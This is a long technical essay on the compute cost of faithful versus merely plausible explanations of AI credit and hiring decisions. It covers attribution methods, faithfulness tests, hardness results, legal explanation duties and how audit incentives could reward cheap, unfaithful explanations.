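# The compute cost of faithful AI explanations and incentives in mandated audits

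## Explanation duties, audits and the argument about cost

Firms increasingly use AI models to make or prepare decisions about people. Some laws require firms to give the affected person reasons, and others require developers to let outsiders inspect their systems and practices. Researchers have built many methods for getting reasons out of a model, and the computation these methods need differs by factors of thousands. Those that need less can produce reasons that convince a reader but misdescribe the model. If the law accepts such reasons, firms may have little incentive to pay for better ones.

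In the United States, a lender that scores loan applications with a model and refuses applicants with poor scores must tell them why. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of the rule, the lender must disclose the principal reasons but need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A reason as short as "length of residence" is enough, and the bureau doubts that giving more than four reasons is helpful. However, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

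### Two ways to produce the reasons

With some models the lender can simply read the reasons off. Logistic regression, a traditional model in credit scoring, multiplies each fact about the applicant by a fixed weight and adds up the products:

log-odds of default = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here each x is a fact, such as income, and each β is its weight. The product β₁x₁ is exactly what the first fact contributed. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, compare such a model with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and has no single weight for each fact.

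Nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly from a model like XGBoost or a neural network, so the lender needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes after the decision. This explanation is usually an attribution, which scores how much each part of the input influenced the output. Geng and colleagues report that lenders commonly use the attribution tools SHAP, which builds on the Shapley values described below, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behavior around a single case.

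Suppose the lender's model is a neural network that reads the application as text, 512 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The natural unit of compute is the model pass, one run of the model. A forward pass goes from input to output, and the lender has already run one to score the application. A backward pass goes through the same network in reverse and computes a gradient for each token, which is how fast the score would change if the token's numerical representation changed slightly. A single backward pass covers all 512 tokens, so the lender needs only about one extra model pass to rank them. It can then turn the top of the ranking into four reasons and post the letter.

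Other methods also take little compute. In *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers*, Schwarzenberg, Feldhus and Möller (2021) train a second network to imitate the attributions of a compute-heavy method. This again takes one extra pass per decision, but there is no exact guarantee of accuracy on new inputs. The lender could also give the application and the model's output to a language model and ask which facts mattered. Geng and colleagues tested this approach on three commercial models.

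The more compute-intensive method uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. The lender starts from a blank application, puts the tokens back one at a time in random order, and reruns the model after each. Each token gets credit for the resulting change in the score. The lender repeats this with other random orders and averages each token's credits. Schwarzenberg and colleagues calculate that with 20 orders and 512 tokens, one explanation takes 20 × 512 = 10,240 passes through the model.

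The averaging matters when facts overlap. For example, a model's risk score might be 0.1 for a blank application, 0.5 if it shows only a past default, 0.5 if it shows only a short job history, and 0.6 if it shows both. Adding the default first gives it a credit of 0.4 and leaves 0.1 for the job history; the opposite order swaps the credits. Each fact's credit averages 0.25, and together they account for the whole rise of 0.5. A gradient describes the model only at the finished application, where the score may have levelled off, so it can give both facts almost no credit and rank a trivial fact above them.

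The Shapley attribution reports the average effect of restoring tokens to a particular blank input. A different blank would give different scores, so the attribution is not true by definition. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model's output depended on, under a stated test, so running many passes through the model does not prove that an explanation is faithful. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The applicant reading the letter can judge only whether the explanation is plausible.

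The difference is trivial for one letter. But a duty to explain can mean one explanation for every decision, and a lender that refuses 100,000 people a year would need about a billion passes for Shapley attributions and 100,000 for gradients. The cost gap is the extra cost of a faithful explanation over the cheapest one that the recipient or regulator would accept. Its size in money depends on the model as well as on this ten-thousand-fold difference in passes. Ten thousand passes through a small credit model may well cost less than the postage on the letter, but the same number through a large language model may cost more.

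### Explaining decisions and submitting to audit

The lender owes this duty to the individual applicant for each decision. Europe has a comparable duty. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), describes a case in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit automatically. The court held that the customer could demand a description of the "procedure and principles actually applied" that was clear enough to show which personal data the system had used and how.

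Audit duties serve a different purpose from duties to explain individual decisions. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. These are firms with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computation. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules on safety frameworks, which are published documents describing how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The audit does not explain to a borrower why a loan was refused. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines its subject as third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with evaluation of their systems and practices against standards.

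The duty to explain decisions and the duty to undergo audits are separate, though people often confuse them. A lender can owe applicants reasons for years without any outsider checking them, and passing every annual audit may not require a developer to explain any decision to the person it affected. The argument about cost depends on both duties applying to the same explanation, as when the provider (the firm that runs the model and owes the explanation) tells an applicant "we refused you because of your length of residence" and an outside auditor checks whether that is true.

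How much auditors can check depends on their access to the model, which comes in roughly three levels. At the lowest level, they see only past decisions and their explanations, as a consumer group would if it collected refusal letters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study this level in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* because they think it is the most realistic where providers disclose as little as they can.

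At the next level, the auditor may submit any application, real or invented, and observe the output. Brundage and colleagues call this black-box access. It is enough to recompute a Shapley attribution, which only requires rerunning the model, but not to compute a gradient directly. For that the auditor needs the weights, the numbers inside the model that are set by training. Access to the weights and everything else inside the model is called white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) both place a gray-box level in between, where outsiders see some internal values, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, but not the whole model.

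### The argument in five steps

The worry that explanation laws will favor cheap and unfaithful tools comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Faithful explanations cost far more to produce than plausible ones.
2. Auditors cannot cheaply tell the two apart.
3. The law does not demand faithfulness in a form that anyone can test.
4. Money for audits is short.
5. Firms that minimize cost therefore choose the cheap tool, and it becomes the norm.

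Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) come close to this conclusion in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. They warn that AI governance could turn into a "box-ticking" exercise in which legal thresholds replace scientific standards, but they attribute this to unreliable explanation methods and loosely worded laws. The five-step argument adds compute cost as a reason, which leads to the prediction that the problem should be worst where the cost gap is widest.

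**Premise 1 (cost).** A method that needs little compute and passes the same faithfulness tests as the compute-heavy ones would refute this premise. So would a finding that the heavy calculation becomes practical when set up sensibly. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) offers a possible example of the second. The method sorts the facts about an applicant into six blocks and compares the applicant with a reference applicant who passed, swapping whole blocks between the two. Six blocks allow only 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so 64 model evaluations per reference applicant give the Shapley values exactly, with no sampling. The results are coarser, since a block's value does not generally equal the sum of the values of the facts inside it, but this may matter little for a letter with room for four reasons. A finding of this kind would count against the premise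 for credit models, but not for language models that read long documents.

**Premise 2 (checking).** The provider controls both the model and the procedure that explains it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give the example of a company that screens job applicants and slants its explanations to look fair. An auditor who suspects this has to test the explanations against the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) that each test means replacing a factor and rerunning the model, so a limited budget covers only some of the factors.

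The premise would fail if a small number of tests were enough, given the access auditors actually get. A small number may be enough, because an auditor need not redo all the provider's work. If a tenth of the lender's letters misreport the model, an auditor who draws thirty at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.9³⁰). Thirty Shapley attributions take about 307,000 passes, compared with the billion the lender would need for the year. This calculation assumes that the auditor can query the model freely and that the test settles each case. The premise is plausible mainly because these assumptions may not hold.

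**Premise 3 (law).** The premise is that a lender or an auditor cannot tell from the law which measurement decides whether a stated reason is accurate. The law does call for true explanations, since the CFPB explicitly asks for accuracy and the CJEU asks for the principles "actually applied". But the CFPB's comment does not prescribe a single method for selecting reasons. A statute, guideline or judgment that named a test and a passing mark would refute the premise, and so would a record of regulators penalizing firms because their stated reasons failed a technical check. The CJEU has already provided a partial counterexample by suggesting that a provider might tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Anyone who can query the model can check such a statement with a single rerun.

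**Premise 4 (money)** could be challenged with data on what auditors charge, what regulators spend, and what share of either would go on computation. If staff time costs far more than model passes, compute does not limit the audit, even when money is short. Under the Illinois Act the developer pays the auditor, so the available money depends less on a public budget than on what the developer agrees to buy. Brundage and colleagues expect audit costs to rise with the level of assurance and to fall somewhat with automation, but not to disappear. The premise is also weaker on its own than it appears in the list, because a small budget is sufficient if the check is cheap enough.

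**Step 5 (choice).** The conclusion follows only if firms gain by choosing the cheap tool, and a simple model gives the condition. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a party gains V if a misleading report passes and loses L if someone catches it. Let p be the overall chance of being caught, which is the chance that an audit takes place multiplied by the detection probability (the chance that an audit, once held, exposes the problem). Write G for the cost gap. Misreporting then stops paying when

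p(V + L) ≥ V + G.

In the version above, the signs of the two cost terms that make up G follow from the paper's payoffs. The paper itself prints these signs reversed.

Suppose the lender has nothing to hide and wants only to save computation, so V is zero. If the cost gap is ten cents a letter, and auditors check one letter in a hundred and detect half of the misleading letters they check, then p is 0.005 and a penalty of $20 per misleading letter is enough to remove the financial reason to mislead. Now suppose the false reason also conceals a practice worth $50 per applicant. The required penalty rises to $9,970. The cost gap accounts for only $20 of that, so computing costs have little effect on the decision when a firm has something to hide.

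The conclusion can also fail if a firm's main cost is not compute. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025) estimates that a right to explanation costs a firm 23 cents per person when it decides which customers to target. This figure is the profit lost by using rules simple enough to explain, and it excludes the cost of model passes.

Competition works in the opposite direction. Brundage and colleagues describe a market in which careful developers spend more on safety while less careful ones make similar claims and spend less. The same could happen with explanations if buyers and regulators cannot tell faithful ones from unfaithful ones. Comparing firms under the same law would help separate these possibilities. If lenders with small models, for which faithful explanations cost very little to produce, issue unfaithful explanations as often as firms with large models, then compute is not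 the cause.

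## What makes an explanation faithful

Testing whether faithful explanations take more compute than plausible ones requires a way to tell the two apart. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) illustrates the distinction with an imaginary system that explains a model's answers by highlighting parts of a text. The system highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the words more convincing, so they trust the right answers more often and make better decisions, even though the highlighting reveals nothing about how the model reached its answers.

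Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither users' success with an explanation nor their opinions of it can measure its faithfulness. Anyone who could judge by looking at an explanation whether it matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

A correct explanation can also look wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) describes a model trained on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. The model refuses one applicant but would accept them if the requested amount were 38 higher. A letter that gave this reason would look like a mistake, so a lender might prefer to give a reason that sounds more sensible.

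Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation leaves something out because it is simpler than the model, so a critic can nearly always find an input where it fails. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

### Two ways to measure faithfulness

One approach is to replace a single factor in the input and see whether the output changes. Zhang and colleagues define the interventional influence of factor j as

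Δⱼ = P(M(x with factor j replaced by v) ≠ M(x)),

where M is the model, x is the input and v is a randomly drawn replacement. An influence of 0 means that no replacement changes the output, and 1 means that every replacement does.

In one example, a language model must say which of two candidates is more likely to be hired. Candidate A is a 28-year-old White man with three years of experience who arrives on time. Candidate B is a 35-year-old Black woman with five years of experience who arrives five minutes late. The job requires punctuality and strong qualifications. The model picks A and rates how much each of five factors influenced its answer.

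| Factor | Model's rating | Measured influence | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (race, gender, age) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Behavior (lateness) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Context (job requirements) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Qualifications | 0.0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Framing of the question | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |

Replacing "White man" with "Asian woman" leaves the answer unchanged, while removing the punctuality requirement switches it to B. The model overrated lateness and underrated the framing. Its score, one minus the average squared error, is 0.80, where 1 is perfect. Rating every factor 0.5 would score at least 0.75, so 0.80 is a modest result. The five language models that Zhang and colleagues tested averaged only 0.709 on questions of this kind.

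The measured influence is an estimate. Zhang and colleagues try three replacements per factor, so a factor that changes the answer for 20% of replacements will show no effect about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

The other approach suits explanations that state a rule. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat an explanation as a region around the case, together with a simple rule that is supposed to match the model inside that region. The local loss is how often the two disagree:

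L = P(g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ in R),

where f is the model, g is the rule, R is the region and x′ is a random case from it. (The paper's formula has f(x) in place of f(x′), but its definition in words matches this version.) Suppose a letter tells an applicant that the lender refuses people with similar finances who have lived at their address for less than two years. If the model accepts 15% of those people, the local loss is 0.15.

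Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg grade all of a provider's explanations together by setting a tolerance, such as 0.1, and measuring the share of explanations whose loss is at least that large. They prefer this to an average, which would not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones. The test does not apply to Shapley attributions, because they are scores and do not specify a region or a rule.

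### Why the result depends on the test

The statement "we refuse everyone who is identical to you in every respect" has zero local loss because it covers a region with only one point, but the applicant learns nothing from it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore also measure what share of all cases the region covers, and they regard a low loss as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a provider. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) add the requirement that an informative explanation must narrow down what the model could predict for other inputs, which would exclude the single-point explanation.

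Interventional influence depends on the replacement values. In the templates that Zhang and colleagues use for such questions, replacing the framing means reversing the question, for example by asking who is less likely to be hired. Any competent model would then change its answer, so the measured influence of 1 provides little information about hiring. When they tried two other sets of replacements, the average scores barely changed, but the results for individual factors changed noticeably. This matters for refusal letters, which name individual factors. The score also depends on how the factors are grouped. Merging the five factors into two groups raised the average score from 0.709 to 0.794, although the models and their answers stayed the same.

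*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 attribution methods all simulate removing features, but differ in how they remove them, which model behavior they examine and how they summarize the effect. Some methods set a feature to zero, others average over values from other cases, and a few train a separate model without it. The way features are removed can change the reasons a lender reports, just as the choice of blank application can.

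Tests that replace one factor at a time also miss interactions. In the earlier lending example, the risk score was 0.6 with both a past default and a short job history, 0.5 with either one alone and 0.1 with neither. Suppose the lender refuses everyone who scores above 0.4. Removing either fact alone doesn't change the decision, so each has an interventional influence of zero, but removing both reverses it. An explanation that rated both facts as irrelevant would be badly wrong but get a perfect score on the single-factor test. Testing every combination would reveal the problem, but m factors have 2ᵐ combinations.

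Two reasonable tests of the same explanation can give opposite results. Suppose a model puts the probability of refusal at 0.9 for an applicant with a past default, a low income and a large loan request. The default alone would give 0.5, and the low income alone would give 0.2, because it matters mainly in combination with the large loan. Deleting the default from the full application lowers the probability to 0.8, while deleting the low income lowers it to 0.6. An explanation that ranks the default above the low income would therefore pass a test that considers each factor alone but fail a test that deletes each factor in turn.

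- **Sufficiency** keeps only the stated reason and measures how far the probability falls, with a smaller fall being better. It falls by 0.4 for the default and 0.7 for the income, so the default is the better explanation.
- **Comprehensiveness** deletes the stated reason and measures the fall, with a larger fall being better. It falls by 0.1 for the default and 0.3 for the income, so the income is the better explanation.

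Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals can occur between these two measures, and between either of them and infidelity, which compares the output changes an attribution predicts with the actual changes. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open what an explanation claims, which comparisons are relevant to that claim and how to combine the results. On this view, no single definition of faithfulness determines which test to use, so evaluators have to justify their choices by what the explanation is for.

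Faithfulness metrics often disagree in practice too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarizes experiments by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular metrics correlated only weakly with each other, and the method that scored highest on one metric often scored lowest on another.

### Evidence on popular methods

An imperfect test can still reveal some unfaithful explanations. If an explanation reflects what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this idea to attributions that highlight the important pixels in an image. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and in a second experiment trained networks on randomly shuffled labels.

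Plain gradients passed both checks, as did GradCAM, a gradient-based method that highlights broader areas. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero along the way. It takes about as much compute as the plain gradient, so compute does not explain its failure.

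*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing the check. Researchers still use it; for example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer kind of vision model. However, the check is weak, because passing it shows that an explanation depends on the model but not that it describes the model correctly.

Methods also contradict each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often run into conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They then compared six methods on four datasets. One of their measures is the share of top features that two explanations have in common:

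feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k.

This measure can overstate how much the methods agree. On COMPAS, a dataset with seven facts about each criminal defendant, k was 5, and any two lists of five out of seven must share at least three. Stricter measures showed less agreement. On news articles, most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, agreement depended on the unit being scored. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large patches, while two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

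More computation would probably not have removed these conflicts. Krishna and colleagues generally increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, and for COMPAS they computed exact Shapley values from all 128 combinations of facts.

They also asked 25 people to choose between conflicting explanations. Participants picked KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it. Of the reasons they gave for their choices, 32% were that one explanation matched their intuition better, which is a judgment of plausibility. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

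Later work has tried to reduce or explain the disagreement in these 2022 results. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different methods agree about them. This would make refusal letters more consistent, although two methods can agree and both be wrong. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets and found that different types of model often receive different attributions even when their predictions are equivalent. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that some faithfulness tests assume that models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Under that assumption, the finding would count against the attribution methods. But the models may be using different facts to reach the same predictions, which is easy when the facts overlap.

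### What attributions cannot show

Mathematical results limit what anyone can infer from an attribution, however much compute goes into it. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, such as a blank application. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients moves from the baseline to the actual input in small steps and adds up each feature's gradients along the way.

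Suppose a model's approval score depends only on income. The score rises from 0.1 at zero income to 0.8 at $40,000 and then slowly declines, passing 0.7 at $50,000. Completeness requires an attribution of +0.6 for an applicant who earns $50,000, because income accounts for the whole difference from the zero-income baseline. The applicant may infer that earning more would help, but a slightly higher income would lower the score.

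Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version. Take any two ways in which a model might respond to small changes in a feature, and any test that uses only a complete and linear attribution to tell them apart. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting the behavior when it is present, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of ruling it out when it is absent. The attribution guarantees nothing better than random guessing.

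This is a worst-case result, so the paper also reports experiments on eight datasets, one of them about credit approval, with ten neural networks for each. The experiments used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, including plain gradients, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. So for questions about small changes, an explanation that takes one backward pass can be more faithful than one that takes thousands.

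Repeatedly querying a model can detect whether its output depends on a feature. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change too fast, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 evaluations detect a dependence over 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

Günther and colleagues reach similar conclusions for more kinds of explanation. They prove that SHAP explanations are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, and that gradients are uninformative if it could be any differentiable function. Both become informative once the recipient knows the model is simple enough, for example that its trees have limited depth. A lender could therefore make its explanations more useful by disclosing such a limit, without any extra computation per letter.

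*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) shows that when two features are strongly correlated, such as income and debt-to-income ratio, retraining can produce equally good models that rank them in opposite orders. Any single ranking applied to all those models must misdescribe some of them, unless it declares a tie. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings of this kind. Averaging SHAP over at least 25 separately trained models cut the reversals to below 1%, but it required training all those models and left interchangeable features tied.

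An unstable explanation can still be faithful. If a lender retrains its model and the main reason for a refusal changes from income to debt ratio, each refusal letter may be correct about the model that produced it. The average over 25 models could be less faithful to the single model that refused the applicant.

### Two top reasons for the same refusal

Suppose a lender calculates risk as

risk = 0.1 + 0.1d + 0.5dm²,

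where d is the applicant's debt and m is their record of missed payments, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The lender refuses anyone above 0.62. An applicant with d = 1 and m = 1 has a risk of 0.7, compared with 0.1 for a blank application with both set to 0.

| | Debt | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Shapley values rank debt as the top reason, while integrated gradients ranks missed payments first, even though both methods are complete and linear, use the same baseline and have no sampling error.

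Direct tests on the model also disagree about which factor matters more. Removing the debt entirely lowers the risk by 0.6, while removing the missed payments lowers it by 0.5, so debt matters more by this test. But reducing the missed payments by a tenth brings the risk to 0.605, which the lender accepts, while reducing the debt by a tenth brings it only to 0.64, which the lender still refuses.

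Each attribution faithfully reports the quantity it calculates. But when the lender shortens it to "principal reason: debt", the applicant can no longer tell which quantity that is. The statement is true if it means that the absence of debt would have made the largest difference, but misleading if the applicant takes it as advice about what to improve first. With only two facts, the lender can list both, but with dozens of facts and room for four reasons, the choice of method can determine which facts the applicant never hears about.

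Shanklin and colleagues examined a similar choice in a procedure that a US bank proposed for choosing the reasons given in refusal notices. The procedure ranks possible notices of a fixed length by their average Shapley contribution. They found that the setting justified some of the procedure's choices but did not settle others.

A lender can exploit this gap if it is allowed to choose the method after seeing the results. It could run both methods for every applicant and send whichever top reason is less embarrassing, and each letter would pass a test suited to the method behind it. An auditor could object only if the lender had committed to one method and one baseline beforehand.

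## The compute cost of input attributions

A lender that commits to one attribution method and one baseline can calculate in advance how many model passes each refusal letter will take. The counts below are for a neural network that takes 512-token applications as input. Here f(x) is the model's score for application x, xᵢ is one token, and b is the blank application.

### Pass counts for five methods

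The plain **gradient** needs one backward pass for all 512 tokens:

scoreᵢ = |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|.

**Integrated gradients** takes the gradient at s points on a straight line from the blank application to the real one and averages the results:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ)/s × Σₖ ∂f(b + (k/s)(x − b))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to s.

Each point takes a forward and a backward pass. Schwarzenberg and colleagues use 20 points, for a total of 40 passes however long the application is. They cite 20 to 300 points as the usual range, so a careful user might run 600 passes.

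**Occlusion** deletes one token at a time and records the fall in the score, f(x) − f(x without xᵢ). A 512-token input takes 512 passes, one per token. Like any test that removes a single factor, occlusion misses facts that overlap, because deleting one leaves the other to support the score.

**LIME** makes N copies of the application, deletes a random set of tokens from each, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a linear formula to the outputs:

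g(z) = c₀ + c₁z₁ + … + c₅₁₂z₅₁₂,

where zᵢ is 1 if the copy kept token i and 0 if it did not. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit, and the coefficients are the attribution. The user chooses N. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, describe the fit as sparse, which means that it sets most coefficients to zero. Without sparsity, N would have to be at least 513 to determine 513 coefficients.

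**Shapley sampling** averages each token's credit over s random orders:

φᵢ = (1/s) × Σₖ [f(tokens before i in order k, plus i) − f(tokens before i in order k)].

Restoring the tokens in one order takes 512 passes rather than 1,024, because the output after restoring one token is also the starting point for the next. *ShaplEIG* (2026) explains that KernelSHAP instead fits a linear formula to the outputs for sampled subsets, using a regression designed so that the coefficients estimate the Shapley values.

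| Method | Extra passes | For 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, s points | 2s | 40 (s = 20) |
| Occlusion | one per token | 512 |
| LIME, N copies | N | at least 513 without sparsity |
| Shapley sampling, s orders | s × tokens | 10,240 (s = 20) |
| Exact Shapley values by brute force | 2 to the power of the number of tokens | about 10¹⁵⁴ |

These counts treat all passes alike, so they slightly understate the compute that gradient methods use. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) timed several methods on forecasting models. One gradient took about as long as 2.5 forward passes, and integrated gradients with 32 points took about as long as 91.

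Schwarzenberg and colleagues compare the pass counts with the compute needed to train the classifier. Training on 100,000 examples, ten times each, takes a million forward and a million backward passes. Integrated gradients reaches that total after 2,000,000 / 40 = 50,000 explanations, and Shapley sampling after 195. A lender explaining 100,000 refusals a year would therefore need twice the training compute with integrated gradients, or about 512 times the training compute with Shapley sampling. If the classifier started from a pretrained language model, these ratios are too high, because the calculation leaves out pretraining.

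### Which exact explanations are hard to compute

Exact Shapley values average over every subset of the input, which can take an infeasible 10¹⁵⁴ model runs if done directly. Some models allow a shortcut, and complexity theory can show where to look for one. A problem can be solved in polynomial time if the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed answers a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for an NP-hard problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the correct answers to any problem whose answers can be checked in polynomial time, and counting them is generally thought to be much harder than finding one.

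Because Shapley values are complete, a model's average output can be computed from their sum and one more run of the model. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that if the features are independent, a fast way to compute the average also gives a fast way to compute Shapley values. The average is easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees, but #P-hard for logistic regression and neural networks with sigmoid units.

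The result for logistic regression is surprising, since a lender can read the reasons for a decision directly from such a model. A lender can avoid the #P-hard problem by explaining the log-odds instead of the probability of default. The log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, so each feature's Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average. The probability is a nonlinear function of that sum, so this formula doesn't apply to it.

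*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) found that Shapley values for an ensemble of decision trees can be computed in polynomial time when the ensemble outputs a number, but are hard to compute when it outputs a class. A lender that uses XGBoost can therefore quickly get exact Shapley values for the risk score, but not for the decision to accept or refuse.

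How hard an attribution is to compute also depends on how the method fills in missing facts. It can take a missing income from a random applicant, or only from applicants who match on the facts that aren't missing. For trees, Marzouk and colleagues show that the random version takes polynomial time even when the features depend on each other, while the restricted version is NP-hard on a real dataset. TreeSHAP, the standard algorithm for trees, typically computes the random version. Van den Broeck and colleagues gave an example in which TreeSHAP, as first described, computed the restricted version incorrectly. They also proved that the restricted version is #P-hard on real datasets, so a polynomial-time fix is unlikely.

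Exact Shapley values are hard to compute for neural networks, even in the simplest variant, which uses a single fixed baseline. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) investigates the cause in binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. For these networks, exact Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time if the width is limited, but remain hard to compute if only the depth is limited.

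Refusal letters could instead give a sufficient reason, a set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a past default, and also anyone with a low income who wants a large loan. An applicant who meets all three conditions has two sufficient reasons that cannot be shortened: the default, which is the smallest, and the low income together with the large loan.

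*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) summarizes how hard it is to find such reasons. For a decision tree, a reason that cannot be shortened can be found in polynomial time, but finding the smallest one is NP-hard. Finding the smallest is harder still for a neural network, because even checking that a proposed reason is sufficient can be intractable. The smallest set of facts whose change would reverse the decision can be found in polynomial time for trees, but finding it is NP-hard for neural networks. The paper's own results show that, if a fixed dataset stands in for the population, a reason that holds on average across all applicants and cannot be shortened can be found in polynomial time, even for neural networks. A lender may therefore find it easier to describe its general policy than to justify one refusal.

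### What the hardness results leave open

A hardness result means no fast method is likely to work for every model of a given kind. A fast method may still work for the lender's own model, and the lender may not need an exact answer.

In theory, approximation does not always help. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, study rules such as "refuse if (default and low income) or (short job history and large loan)". Under widely believed assumptions, no polynomial-time method can estimate the Shapley values of all such rules to within a chosen percentage. For a slightly broader class of rules, no polynomial-time method can reliably determine which of two features scores higher. This seems to be a serious problem for refusal letters, which depend on a ranking of features.

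But these results concern relative error, and sampling can control absolute error. If the model's score lies between 0 and 1, a token's credit in one random order lies between −1 and 1. A standard bound on averages (Hoeffding's inequality) then gives

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−sε²/2).

About 2,950 orderings of the tokens are enough to estimate a given token's value to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however many tokens there are. The difficult comparisons must therefore be between features with nearly equal scores, where it matters little which one the letter names. The guarantee is less useful when hundreds of tokens contribute 0.002 each, because the error could be 25 times as large as each contribution.

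With 512 tokens, running 2,950 orders takes 1.5 million passes. Under the same bound, the 20 orders in the standard example guarantee only that a token's estimated value is within about 0.6 of its true value, which is too loose to be useful. The credits usually vary much less than the bound allows, so the error is smaller, but the lender can't know how much smaller without running more orders.

Researchers who compare estimators face the same problem. In a test with 50 features, *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) had no exact values to compare against, so it used an estimate from 4,000 evaluations per feature, or 200,000 in total, as the reference.

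### Extra computation without extra faithfulness

If premise 1 is right about how much computation faithfulness requires, methods that use more computation should score higher on faithfulness tests, at least on average. Recent comparisons mostly do not find this.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight image models. A plain gradient took 32 milliseconds per image, integrated gradients 480, LIME 1,488 and occlusion 11,011. The methods did not differ significantly on one of the paper's two faithfulness measures (p = 0.57). On the other, the published scores average 0.14 for the plain gradient, 0.08 for occlusion and −0.07 for LIME across the eight models. The differences on that measure narrowly missed statistical significance after correction, so they don't show that the gradient is better, but they give a buyer little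 reason to pay for occlusion.

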